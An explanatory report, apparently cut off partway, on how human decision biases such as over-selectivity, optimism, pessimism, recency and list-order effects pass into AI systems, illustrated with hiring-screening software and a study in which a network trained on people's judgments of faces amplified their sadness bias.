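# How human decision biases pass into AI systems: selectivity, optimism, pessimism, recent events and list order

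## What it means for a machine to take over a human bias

A cognitive bias is a tendency of human judgement to err repeatedly in the same direction. Psychologists have described dozens of these biases since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, estimate medical risks, rank search results and answer questions. Almost all of them depend on human judgement, because people wrote their rules or produced the examples they learned from. A human bias can therefore pass into a machine, though it does not always do so. A machine can also make errors that resemble a human bias but have causes unrelated to people.

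This report covers biases in selecting and forecasting: using too few of the facts, setting the bar too high, expecting too much or too little of the future, relying too much on recent events, and favouring whatever comes first in a list. Public discussion of "AI bias" is mostly about unequal treatment by race or sex. The two kinds of bias can overlap, as when an overly strict hiring rule harms one group most, but a system can also be far too pessimistic about everyone.

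### Error against a standard

Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for an unbiased one, and official definitions differ on what that standard is. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, describes statistical bias as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average, so the standard is the truth. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report (TR 24027) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which makes equal treatment the standard.

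ISO/IEC gives the example of an employer who turns down every applicant. This policy is unbiased in the sense that it draws no distinctions between applicants, although qualified applicants would think it unfair. If bias instead means systematic error about who could do the job, the same employer is biased, because he rejects every suitable applicant and never makes the opposite error.

Errors of selection and forecasting need the second kind of measurement. The standard for a forecast is how often the event actually happens, and the standard for a selection is who or what would have turned out suitable. For a list, the standard is that an item's position should not affect how it is treated. Research on people shows that these standards are sometimes very hard to apply.

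### How people err

Optimism bias means rating good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than the evidence warrants. The classic study is Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of 42 events differed from those of their classmates. The events included good ones, such as owning a home and living past 80, and bad ones, such as lung cancer and an early heart attack. If everyone judged correctly, the answers should average out to no difference, because the students were comparing themselves with one another. Overall, the students put their own chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones.

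Weinstein measured optimism by how people rated their own chances compared with other people's. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* distinguishes this comparative optimism from absolute optimism, where someone's estimate is too optimistic compared with an objective figure, such as the real odds of winning a lottery. Researchers mostly used the comparison because nobody knew any given student's real risk. This was reasonable, but the method can show a bias where none exists.

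*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) uses a thought experiment to show how accurate answers can look optimistic. Suppose people know their own future perfectly and rate their risk of lung cancer from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). About 6% of people in the UK get the disease, and they answer +3. The other 94% know they won't get it and answer a cautious −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. A researcher would read that as optimism, yet nobody has made a mistake. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to answer more than +15, but the scale stops at +3.

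In five studies that controlled for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. The results don't bear on absolute optimism, so people may still be optimistic in that sense. But if the argument is right, most of the evidence for human optimism comes from a method that cannot establish it. Optimism is often easier to test in a machine, because researchers can compare its forecasts with what happened.

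Pessimism bias is the opposite tendency, to rate good outcomes as less likely, or bad ones as more likely, than the evidence warrants. Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found it in the same kind of students by asking about different events. They asked 50 undergraduates to compare themselves with the average person in their course on 28 events, half of them common and half rare. The students thought they were more likely than average to get a speeding ticket or have their heart broken before 40, and less likely than average to own an island or win a Nobel Prize. The effect for common bad events was weak in this first study, reaching significance for only two of seven, but it held up in a second study with 101 students and more events.

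When the students rated their own chances and the average person's chances separately, and Kruger and Burrus subtracted one from the other, the pessimism turned into optimism about the same events. For common bad events, the direct comparison averaged +0.26 (more likely to happen to me), while the subtraction gave −0.32 (less likely). Kruger and Burrus suspect that both judgements are real in some sense. Harris and colleagues would attribute much of the pattern in the direct comparisons to statistics. On either view, the claim that people are pessimistic about an event is incomplete without a description of how they were asked.

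Kruger and Burrus favour an explanation that is itself a bias, excessive selectivity, one form of which is using too few of the relevant facts. A sound comparison gives equal weight to one's own chances and the other person's. The students' comparisons closely followed their estimates of their own chances (a partial correlation of 0.66) and hardly followed their estimates of the average person's chances (−0.15). When the question instead asked how likely the average student was to experience the event "compared with you", the students shifted the weight to the average student's chances. People seem to have considered mainly the person the question was about.

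A second form of selectivity is setting the bar so high that suitable cases fail. An employer does this by demanding ten years' experience for work that people learn in two. This form is much harder to demonstrate because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

Recent-event bias means giving recent events more weight than their value for prediction warrants. The cleanest test is a sequence of pure chance, where the recent past has no predictive value. *The Gambler's Fallacy Is Associated with Weak Affective Decision Making* reports on college students guessing in such a task. After streaks of one to three, they mostly repeated a guess that had just won and dropped one that had just lost. After streaks of four or more, they bet on a reversal 58.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. The same students therefore gave the recent past too much weight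 in two opposite directions. Individual rates of betting on a reversal ranged from 0% to 100%, so a machine that learned from a few of these students could pick up almost any habit.

The last bias is about place. Position bias is a choice or score that depends on where an item stands in a list and not only on what the item is. When it favours the top, it is a first-item preference, which psychologists call the primacy effect. (Their "recency effect" favours the end of a list. It is easy to confuse with recent-event bias, which is about time.)

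The evidence for the effect of list order is unusually good because it comes from a list whose order was effectively random. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, e-mailed a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order depended on when each paper cleared some administrative checks, and neither the authors nor the staff tried to influence it. *It's Good to Be First*, by Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, compared papers within the same week. Being listed first brought a paper 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The last paper on the list also got more views and downloads, but not more citations.

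Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that busy readers skim, looking at the first few titles and then stopping. I think the citations matter more for machines. Economists treat citations as a sign of merit, but part of the count came from a position in an e-mail that nobody had chosen. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order in each individual announcement.

### Two routes into a machine

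People can write a bias into a system through its programmed rules, which are instructions, thresholds or weights that a person sets. Older AI systems consist largely of such rules, in the form "if this, then that". ISO/IEC note that human cognitive bias can lead people to specify this explicit knowledge inaccurately. Their example is a designer whose rules fit people like the designer but not the people who will use the system. The IPU's *Generic risks and biases*, part of a guide to AI for parliaments, notes that bias can also enter earlier, when staff describe their working rules to developers, because they may give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. The developers can then program the wrong rule without making any coding errors.

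A machine can also take over a bias by learning. The simplest example is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. Developers collect past cases and give each one a label, the answer that the program should produce. The program contains many adjustable numbers. It produces an answer for each case, and an automatic procedure compares that answer with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers apply the program to new cases.

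This procedure doesn't compare the label with the truth. The label is often a past human judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a recruiter's decision. Suppose each label equals the true value *t*, plus a bias *b* that the labellers share, plus random error that averages to zero. With enough data, a program that minimises its squared error against these labels will give answers close to *t* + *b*, because the random errors cancel out but the shared bias doesn't. A program that gave the true value would have a larger squared error against the labels, which is the only measure used in training.

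A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) describes how such a model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using only what came before. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a mass of text and adjust its numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, many of them from people. Human judgement therefore enters at least twice, first through the text people wrote and later through the answers they preferred.

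The same bias can enter a system by either route. ISO/IEC describe a résumé-screening program that favours years of continuous service, and so marks down carers who return to work after a break. A recruiter could have written that preference into the program as a minimum requirement, or a classifier could have learned it from a company's past hires. An auditor can find and delete the line that sets a minimum, but a learned preference has no such line and has to be corrected in the data.

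### When a resemblance counts as transmission

Researchers often report that a language model "has" a cognitive bias, usually meaning only that its answers resemble those of biased people. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for such errors, explicitly uses the term for a functional resemblance and makes no claim about the underlying process. Transmission is the stronger claim that a human bias caused the same bias in the system. Supporting this claim requires a human source that has the bias, a route by which the bias could reach the system, and an output that changes when the source changes.

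The last requirement matters most, because a source and a route are nearly always easy to suggest. Plenty of human text is optimistic, for example, and every language model is trained on plenty of human text. Researchers can settle the question by retraining the system on labels from different people, or rewriting the rule, and checking whether the bias changes. The two biases need not be the same size, since a system can show a larger bias than its data, which researchers call amplification. But if the source changes a lot and the output doesn't, something else is producing the bias.

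Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran a small version of this experiment on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They tested for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They gave the models summaries of three scientific papers, which put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times that of a gain, and then offered them a series of gambles. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the stronger it was in the models' choices, even though the text described it as a bias. The output followed its source, but the source was text in the prompt rather than training data. The experiment therefore shows that models can pick up a bias by reading about it, but leaves open whether they got their usual biases by reading about them in training.

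Another of their experiments shows why researchers also need to check whether the human source is biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih described two invented currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since the currencies were worth the same, this shows only that people like more money. The models still favoured Tenits afterwards, as if people had preferred the currency itself, so their output followed the text even though the people it described had no bias to pass on.

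A machine can show the same bias as people without having taken it over from them. People and machines may share a cause, such as limited memory, and arrive at the same error separately, or the machine's design may produce the error by itself. Position bias may be an example of both. Wu and colleagues found that early information influenced people more when their memory was loaded, and they argue that models which read from left to right favour early text because of how they are built. Faulty equipment can also bias a system without any human bias being involved, as in ISO/IEC's example of a failing sensor whose readings skew the system.

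Changing the training data or the design can help distinguish these explanations. If the bias comes from people's slant, training on data without that slant should remove the bias. If it comes from the design, it should survive clean data and shrink when engineers alter the design. If both contribute, each change would remove part of the bias. Few outsiders can retrain a large commercial model, so much of the evidence comes from weaker tests, such as comparisons between systems that happened to learn from different people.

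### Are the human biases mistakes at all?

Some psychologists object that many supposed biases are sensible ways of coping with limited time and attention. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue this in detail about people's habit of overestimating how often extreme events such as terrorist attacks occur.

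The argument assumes that people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging them. The obvious method is to imagine each outcome as often as it would really occur. This gives an unbiased estimate but works badly when disasters are rare. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where surviving is worth +1 and dying −1,000,000,000, someone using this method would have to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of declining. For a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash while riding without a helmet, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have even a 50% chance of considering the crash.

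A better method with few samples is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, and then to discount them partly when adding up. Lieder and colleagues derive how often. The error of an estimate has two parts, its squared bias and its variance (how much it jumps about from one attempt to the next). The variance shrinks more slowly as the samples increase, so it is the part to minimise. The variance is smallest when the chance of imagining an outcome *o* is

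$$q(o) \propto p(o) \cdot |\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta U]|$$

where *p(o)* is its real probability, *Δu(o)* is what one would gain or lose by it, and *E[ΔU]* is the average gain or loss to expect from the action. An outcome far from the average gets extra attention in proportion to its distance. The resulting estimates lean towards extremes, but decisions made from them are better. The account also fits some data: the more extreme people found an event, the more they overestimated its frequency.

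Someone who thinks terrorist attacks are far more common than they are is still wrong about their frequency, and biased by that standard. But the bias isn't necessarily foolish, because the same habit can help people make good decisions in a hurry.

The defence of people's habit of dwelling on extremes depends on their shortage of time. A program that learns people's inflated frequencies as labels takes over the error but may not have that shortage, and it may also lack the later discounting. If it can count a million past cases, the human shortcut only makes it perform worse. But if a machine must also decide from a handful of samples, dwelling on extremes can help it for the same reason it helps a person, and its designers might build that in without copying anyone.

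## Hiring software that rejects suitable candidates

Employers that advertise a job online usually get more applications than their staff can read carefully. In *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues report that the average job posting drew almost 120 applicants in the early 2010s. By the end of the decade, corporate postings drew 250, of whom companies typically interviewed four to six. Most employers use software to do the initial screening. If its rules demand more than the job requires, the software is too selective.

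### Rules that people wrote

Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture published *Hidden Workers* in September 2021, but the survey of employers behind it dates from January and February 2020. Fuller and colleagues questioned 2,275 executives online, at least 750 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. All worked for companies with at least 50 employees, and 59% for companies with at least 1,000. Of these employers, 63% used a recruitment management system, software that can filter and rank applications.

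Fuller and colleagues asked those users whether their system filtered out people who could do the job successfully but didn't fit the exact criteria in the job description. The share who said yes was 88% for high-skills jobs and 94% for middle-skills jobs (roughly, those that don't need a university degree).

These figures are shares of employers, not of candidates, and "yes" includes "yes, sometimes", so an employer that had lost a few good applicants could truthfully say yes. Still, around 60% or more said that it happened often or always. The executives were also giving an opinion, since they couldn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed. Accenture advises companies on managing staff, and Fuller is a paid member of one of its programmes, so both had some interest in finding that hiring needs reform. The executives had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in their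 own hiring.

A filter checks one item in an application against a condition. It may keep applicants who have a particular licence, for example, or reject those with a disqualifying item such as a criminal conviction or a gap in employment. Among employers that used software to filter or rank applicants, 48% filtered middle-skills candidates on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a filter rejects an applicant with a seven-month gap regardless of the rest of the résumé, and the recruiter never sees the application.

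Fuller and colleagues found that employers use the gap to judge skill because they believe that people with recent experience have better professional skills. But a gap doesn't show why someone stopped working. A person who had a difficult pregnancy, nursed a sick spouse or moved house for a partner's military posting is rejected just like someone whose skills have faded. The returning carer in ISO/IEC's example is in the same position, except that here the program rejects her outright.

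In this case, it is easy to show that a human belief passed into the software. Somebody entered a setting based on a belief about employment gaps, and changing that setting changes which candidates get through. It is less clear that the belief is a bias, because that depends on whether people with gaps do so much worse at work that rejecting all of them makes sense.

Requirements can also pile up without anyone deciding to be strict. For middle-skills jobs, 72% of employers reused the old posting unchanged or with slight changes, and only 8% wrote a new one. Managers add new requirements and seldom remove any. Over time, fewer people fit the description, and the software screens every applicant against it.

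An invented example shows how quickly mild filters add up. Suppose an employer uses five filters, each of which passes 80% of suitable candidates, and suppose that failing one has nothing to do with failing another. The share of suitable candidates who pass all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Five independent filters that each reject 20% of suitable candidates together reject about two thirds of them, although no single rule looks harsh. The total loss would be 20% if every filter rejected the same people, and 100% if each rejected a different 20%. Real filters probably overlap (someone with a long employment gap also has fewer years of experience), so the loss is likely to be smaller than two thirds.

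The employer may never notice the loss. Suppose 250 people apply, 50 of them are suitable, and each filter passes half of the unsuitable ones. About 16 suitable and 6 unsuitable applicants get through. The share of suitable applicants has risen from 20% to nearly three quarters, so the recruiter sees a strong shortlist and no sign that 34 suitable candidates were rejected.

A recruiter working from the same requirements can make exceptions. She may overlook an eight-month gap because the applicant was caring for a parent. Employers seem to bend their requirements often, since 47% of the business leaders told Fuller and colleagues that half or fewer of their recent middle-skills hires had met everything in the job posting. Software applies the condition to every application unless someone has programmed it to weigh other strengths against the gap. A requirement that people treated as a rough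 preference becomes absolute once someone enters it as a filter, so a program can be more selective than the person who wrote its rules.

Letting recruiters waive a rule improves hiring only if they waive it for the right candidates, though. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites research in which firms made worse hires when people made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions.

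### Screening in 2025 and 2026

AI has become standard in recruiting since that survey (O'Bannon, *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, 2026). Current tools often score how well an applicant matches a job, as well as checking fixed conditions.

Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, is being sued over its job screening. The plaintiff says the screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group.

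Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog's summary of the filings, lists three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday argues that each customer turns on and configures these features, and that Workday made none of the hiring decisions. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the applicants who joined the age claim. The claims, which concern race, sex, age and disability, remain unproven.

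A matching score is less strict than a filter because an applicant who lacks one skill may lose only a few points. But the score measures how closely an applicant matches the job posting, so a suitable candidate still gets a low score if the posting asks for too much. When the recruiter reads only the top of the list, a low score can have the same effect as a rejection. If Workday's account is right, people at each employer still decide how the tools operate, so their biases can still enter the system.

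Applicants' use of AI has given employers a new reason to reject people. In a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) gives a figure of 90% for recruiters. Like the percentages from 2020, these are shares of employers who admit to such mistakes, not shares of candidates who were wrongly rejected.

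*81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (Michelle, 2026) reports that four in five US job seekers have been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (Human Resources Director, 2026) draws on a Greenhouse survey of 2,832 people. This is weak evidence of excessive selectivity, because when 250 people apply and the company interviews six, the other 244 get no conversation even if the company chooses perfectly.

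### Learning from those who got through

A program can also learn from a company's past hiring which candidates to select. But that record is incomplete, because the company knows how its interviewees did but not how the people it rejected would have done.

Li and colleagues describe two common ways of handling these missing outcomes, and both build the recruiters' judgement into the data. Some developers train the program to predict the recruiter's decision, which exists for every applicant. The program learns to copy the recruiters, including any habit of rejecting people with employment gaps. Other developers count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. If recruiters have always rejected theatre graduates, the data will record every theatre graduate as a failure. Training only on people who got an interview avoids these false failures, but it leaves the program with little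 data on the kinds of people who rarely got one.

Li and colleagues trained their own models only on applicants who had been interviewed. Their data covered 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company (one of the 500 largest in the US) from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their online applications. About one in ten interviews led to a hire.

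From the applications of 2016 and 2017, Li and colleagues built two models. Each then chose applicants from 2018 and 2019, in the same numbers as the recruiters had. The supervised model estimates an applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed, and picks the applicants with the highest estimates. It therefore looks for people who resemble past successes. The exploring model adds a bonus for being unfamiliar:

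$$\text{score}(X) = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\,\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}\,(X-\bar{X})}$$

*X* is the list of an applicant's characteristics, such as degrees and work history, and *Ê[Y | X]* is the estimated chance of a hire. *X̄* is the average of those characteristics, and *V* is a matrix measuring how much they vary in the training data. The square root is large for an applicant who is far from the average, especially in a characteristic that hardly varies in the data. As the company interviews more people of that kind, *V* grows and the bonus shrinks. The score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data, so if two applicants have the same estimated chance, the one with the more uncertain estimate ranks higher.

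After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues added the results of the chosen ones to the training data and updated both models. They could do this only for people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, because nobody else had a result. The hire rates for the models in this table are therefore estimates:

| Who chose the interviewees | Hire rate among those chosen | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
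|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models did roughly three times as well as the recruiters. The supervised model's selections included less than half the recruiters' share of Black and Hispanic applicants. It chose the same number of people but concentrated on familiar kinds of applicant. The exploring model chose many others and had a hire rate nearly as high, which suggests that the supervised model passed over many suitable people.

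The exploring model's small disadvantage may not last. The supervised model's hire rate seemed to fall over the 16 months, and by the end the two models' rates were practically equal, though the estimates are noisy. In Li and colleagues' simulations where applicant quality changed over time, exploring models learned about the change more effectively.

Li and colleagues estimated the hire rates by filling in missing results using the results of interviewees with similar characteristics. This works if recruiters saw nothing important that the data leave out, which is plausible here because they had little more than the same standardised information and never met the applicants.

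The pattern also holds among people who were interviewed, for whom the results are known. Li and colleagues compared the supervised model with a model they had trained to predict recruiters' choices, and took the top half of interviewees according to each. Of the people whom only the supervised model ranked in the top half, 17% got the job, compared with 7% of those whom only the model of recruiters' choices ranked there.

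The model that imitates recruiters matters in its own right, because a company that trains software to copy its recruiters gets something very similar. It predicted fairly well who would get an interview. Among interviewees, its scores were almost useless for predicting who would get the job, and if anything slightly misleading. Li and colleagues used the same statistical method for both models but changed the label, and with it the sample, since every applicant has an interview decision but only interviewees have a hiring result. This comparison is close to a test of whether human bias passes into a model through its training data. The model trained on recruiters' choices reproduced their poor judgement, while the model trained on later results from the same company largely did not.

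However, the later results are also human judgements. Interviewers and managers decide who gets an offer, and if they share a bias, the supervised model will learn it. A hire rate of 32% means that the model was good at finding people this company would accept, who may not be the people who would do the job well.

### Strict by mistake or on purpose

An employer could reply that its filters are strict on purpose. Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, and a company with 250 applicants and time for six interviews has to reject suitable people whatever method it uses. In the invented example, the filters still left 16 suitable candidates, which is plenty for one vacancy. A crude rule may be worth using despite its errors if it produces a good shortlist in seconds.

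The reply is correct that rejecting suitable people doesn't by itself prove a bias. A fairer standard is that a filter is biased if another rule, at a similar cost, would pick better people for the same number of interview places.

A rule that suits one employer can also do great harm when many use it, because the same people are then rejected everywhere. In a separate survey, Fuller and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people who had looked for work had, on average, applied for 44 jobs over five years and received 1.2 full-time offers. Filters are probably only part of the reason, but an employer that judges its filter by its own shortlist won't see this harm.

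Li and colleagues could test whether stricter screening led to better candidates, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. A recruiter at the 75th percentile for leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The strict recruiters' interviewees got the job no more often than the lenient recruiters' interviewees, and may even have got it slightly less often, so strictness does not appear to have selected better candidates.

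Some applicants got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. An estimated 6% to 9% of them got the job, depending on how the models scored them, compared with 10% of all interviewees. So the strict recruiters may have been rejecting somewhat weaker applicants, but many of those they rejected were good enough for the company to hire.

Recruiters might also have been looking for people who would perform well once hired, even if that meant fewer successful interviews. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires. Among these, the people scored highest by the model that imitated the recruiters were less likely to get a top rating. The sample is small and far from random, but the results don't support the idea that the recruiters were successfully selecting for job performance.

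All of this concerns human recruiters. If an employer programs a filter as a deliberate response to too many applications, it should relax the filter when applicants become scarce. Fuller and colleagues give evidence on both sides. When workers were short in March 2021, about two thirds more job postings than in 2019 said that no experience was necessary, so some employers do relax their requirements when they need to. But employers were already struggling to fill jobs in early 2020, when nearly half of those with filtering or ranking software were rejecting people for a six-month gap in employment and most were reusing old job descriptions. These practices look more like habit than a deliberate response to too many applications.

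An employer could test its gap rule by switching it off for a random tenth of applications, hiding the gaps from the interviewers, and later comparing how people with and without gaps did in interviews and at work. If those with gaps did just as well, the rule was rejecting them for no good reason, but if they did much worse, it was a reasonable way to save time. The exploring model runs a loose version of this experiment continuously, because it keeps sending unfamiliar people to interview and adds their results to its data. A company that always applies the rule collects no such results for the people it rejects.

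## An experiment in which a network learned to see sadness

A laboratory task can have a known right answer for every case, unlike a company's hiring record. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured a small human bias, trained a network on the biased answers and measured the network's bias. They then had new people work with the network to see whether the bias would pass back to humans.

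### A slight tilt becomes a large one

The task used 50 grey-scale faces that ran in small steps from fully sad (rank 1) to fully happy (rank 50). Participants saw an array of 12 of them for half a second and chose whether the faces were, on average, "more sad" or "more happy". The right answer was "more sad" if the average rank was below 25.5. For every array, Glickman and Sharot made a mirror array by replacing each face of rank *r* with one of rank 51 − *r*, so exactly half of the arrays were sad.

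Fifty people judged 100 arrays each. They chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about 3 points. The bias was small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017), and more than half of it came from the first quarter of the task, when people chose "more sad" 56.72% of the time. They also made many mistakes in both directions, and were right about only 63% of the arrays.

People in this experiment tended to read ambiguous expressions negatively. This bias may depend on the short display, since earlier studies had found that people read such expressions more negatively when they see them briefly. The participants didn't forecast anything, so the experiment is better evidence of how a bias passes through labels than of pessimism about the future.

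Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, which finds patterns in images by passing them through layers of adjustable filters. They trained it on the 5,000 arrays that people had judged and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. When the training labels were the true answers, the network was 96% accurate and had a bias of 1 point. When the labels were people's answers, it classified 65.33% of the arrays as sad, a bias of 15 points. Networks with other designs gave similar results.

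This meets the three-part test for transmission: the people had the bias, it reached the network through their labels, and changing the labels changed the network's bias. The network also made the bias about five times as large.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the network classified about 66% of the arrays correctly, slightly better than the people it learned from. The published figures imply that people misjudged about 40% of the happy arrays and 34% of the sad ones, while the network misclassified about 49% of the happy arrays and only 19% of the sad ones.

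### Why the bias grew

A program that learns numerical estimates reproduces its labellers' shared bias at about its original size, so something other than copying must have enlarged the bias in this experiment. Glickman and Sharot suspected that the cause was inconsistency in people's answers. When labels are inconsistent, a network can match more of them by favouring the more common label.

They tested this with two artificial sets of labels, each 53% "sad" to match the 3-point tilt in people's answers. One set was the true answers with 3% of them switched to "sad", and the other was random.

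| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers, 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A bias of 50 points means that the network classified every array as sad. When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so no method can be expected to do better than always answering "sad", which matches 53% of the labels.

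People's answers lie between these extremes, and an invented example shows what happens there. Suppose people call 30% of the arrays sad 80% of the time, another 40% of the arrays sad 55% of the time, and the remaining 30% sad 20% of the time. Overall, they answer "sad" in

$$0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.52$$

or 52% of cases. Now suppose a network learns all three percentages perfectly but has to give a single answer for each array. If it always gives the likelier answer, it classifies every array in the first two groups as sad, which makes 70%. The whole increase comes from the middle group, where a slight majority of human answers has turned into a unanimous verdict.

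The network could instead answer in proportion, choosing "sad" at random for 55% of the middle group and at the matching rate for each of the other groups. Its total share of "sad" answers would stay at 52%. But it would match only 61% of people's answers, compared with 70% for the first method. A developer who wants the most matches will therefore choose the method that enlarges the bias.

The network's result is also very sensitive to people's answers. If people called the middle group sad 45% of the time instead of 55%, their overall share of sad answers would fall from 52% to 48%, and the network's would fall from 70% to 30%.

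Computer scientists had described this effect before. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, showed that even the best possible classifier can end up giving one label nearly always when cases are hard to tell apart. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a more general result for calibrated models, those whose probabilities are right on average. If such a model always gives the likeliest answer, the excess of any answer *y* over its proper share has a ceiling:

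$$\text{bias}(y) \le E[1 - q(y_i, x_i)]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's input for case *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true label, and *q* is the probability the model gives that label. The right-hand side is the model's average error. A perfect model has no error, so it has no excess. When the inputs carry no information, the model always predicts the most common label. In the invented example, which uses people's answers as the true labels, the excess is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.39.

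Dong and colleagues also measured the effect in a commercial file of US voters, whose vendor estimates each voter's race from information such as name and location. In North Carolina, where most voters state their race when they register, the vendor labeled 28.2% fewer voters as African-American than had identified themselves that way. Errors in the model's probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and always choosing the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. The second part arises whenever one group is more common and the evidence about individuals is uncertain, so an exaggerated majority in a system's output isn't by itself a sign of human bias.

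Answering in proportion removed the 11.9 points but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. Dong and colleagues kept accuracy at 84.1% by choosing all the labels together. Their method gives each person as likely a label as possible while making the totals match the model's probabilities. In the invented example, it would label the first group and just over half of the middle group as sad. The total would be 52%, and the network would still match 68% of people's answers. The method can therefore avoid most of the amplification with little loss of accuracy, but it only works when a system can process many cases at once.

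Forcing a choice between two answers explains how a bias can grow, but perhaps not why it grew so much in the faces experiment. People's random errors should largely cancel out over enough examples, so a network that learned the underlying pattern would be far more accurate than the people who labelled its examples. This network reached only 66%, although the same design had reached 96% with clean labels. It had evidently learned to tell the arrays apart rather badly, which would have made it rely more on the more common label. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that the strength of amplification is related to a model's accuracy, capacity, overconfidence and amount of training data, so bias will not always grow by a factor of five.

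Another possible cause is the training method itself, independent of any bias in people. Leino and colleagues found that a standard method gives too much weight to weak clues when examples are scarce. If more of these clues point to one answer, the classifier favors that answer even when the labels are balanced. Removing the overweighted clues reduced the bias without harming accuracy.

Glickman and Sharot didn't report training a network on labels that were erratic but balanced, so it is uncertain how much of the 15 points would have appeared without any human bias. The bias probably accounts for most of it, since the network erred in the same direction as the people and adding the bias to random labels produced the predicted result. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025), which analyses how standard training favours majority groups, describes the theoretical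 foundations of amplification as poorly understood.

### From the network back to people

To test how the network affected people's judgments, Glickman and Sharot recruited another 50 people, who first judged 150 arrays by themselves. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so as a group they had practically no bias. They then judged 300 more arrays in six blocks. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

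The new participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, are more telling. In the first block, 50.72% of these were "more sad". By the last block, 61.44% were, which was still below the network's 65.33%. The participants can't have been copying the network's answer to the array in front of them, so their own way of judging had shifted. The large increase happened when the network learned from people, and the new participants then adopted most of it.

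In a comparison without AI, people took the network's place. They studied 100 arrays with the original participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not detectably more than the original group. Another 50 people then did the task with these human answers shown to them. Their own rate went from 50.6% to 51.45%, a difference well within chance.

In this comparison, the human advice was less biased than the network's, and participants also knew that it came from people. To separate these effects, Glickman and Sharot ran two more versions with false labels, presenting the network's answers as a person's and people's answers as an AI's.

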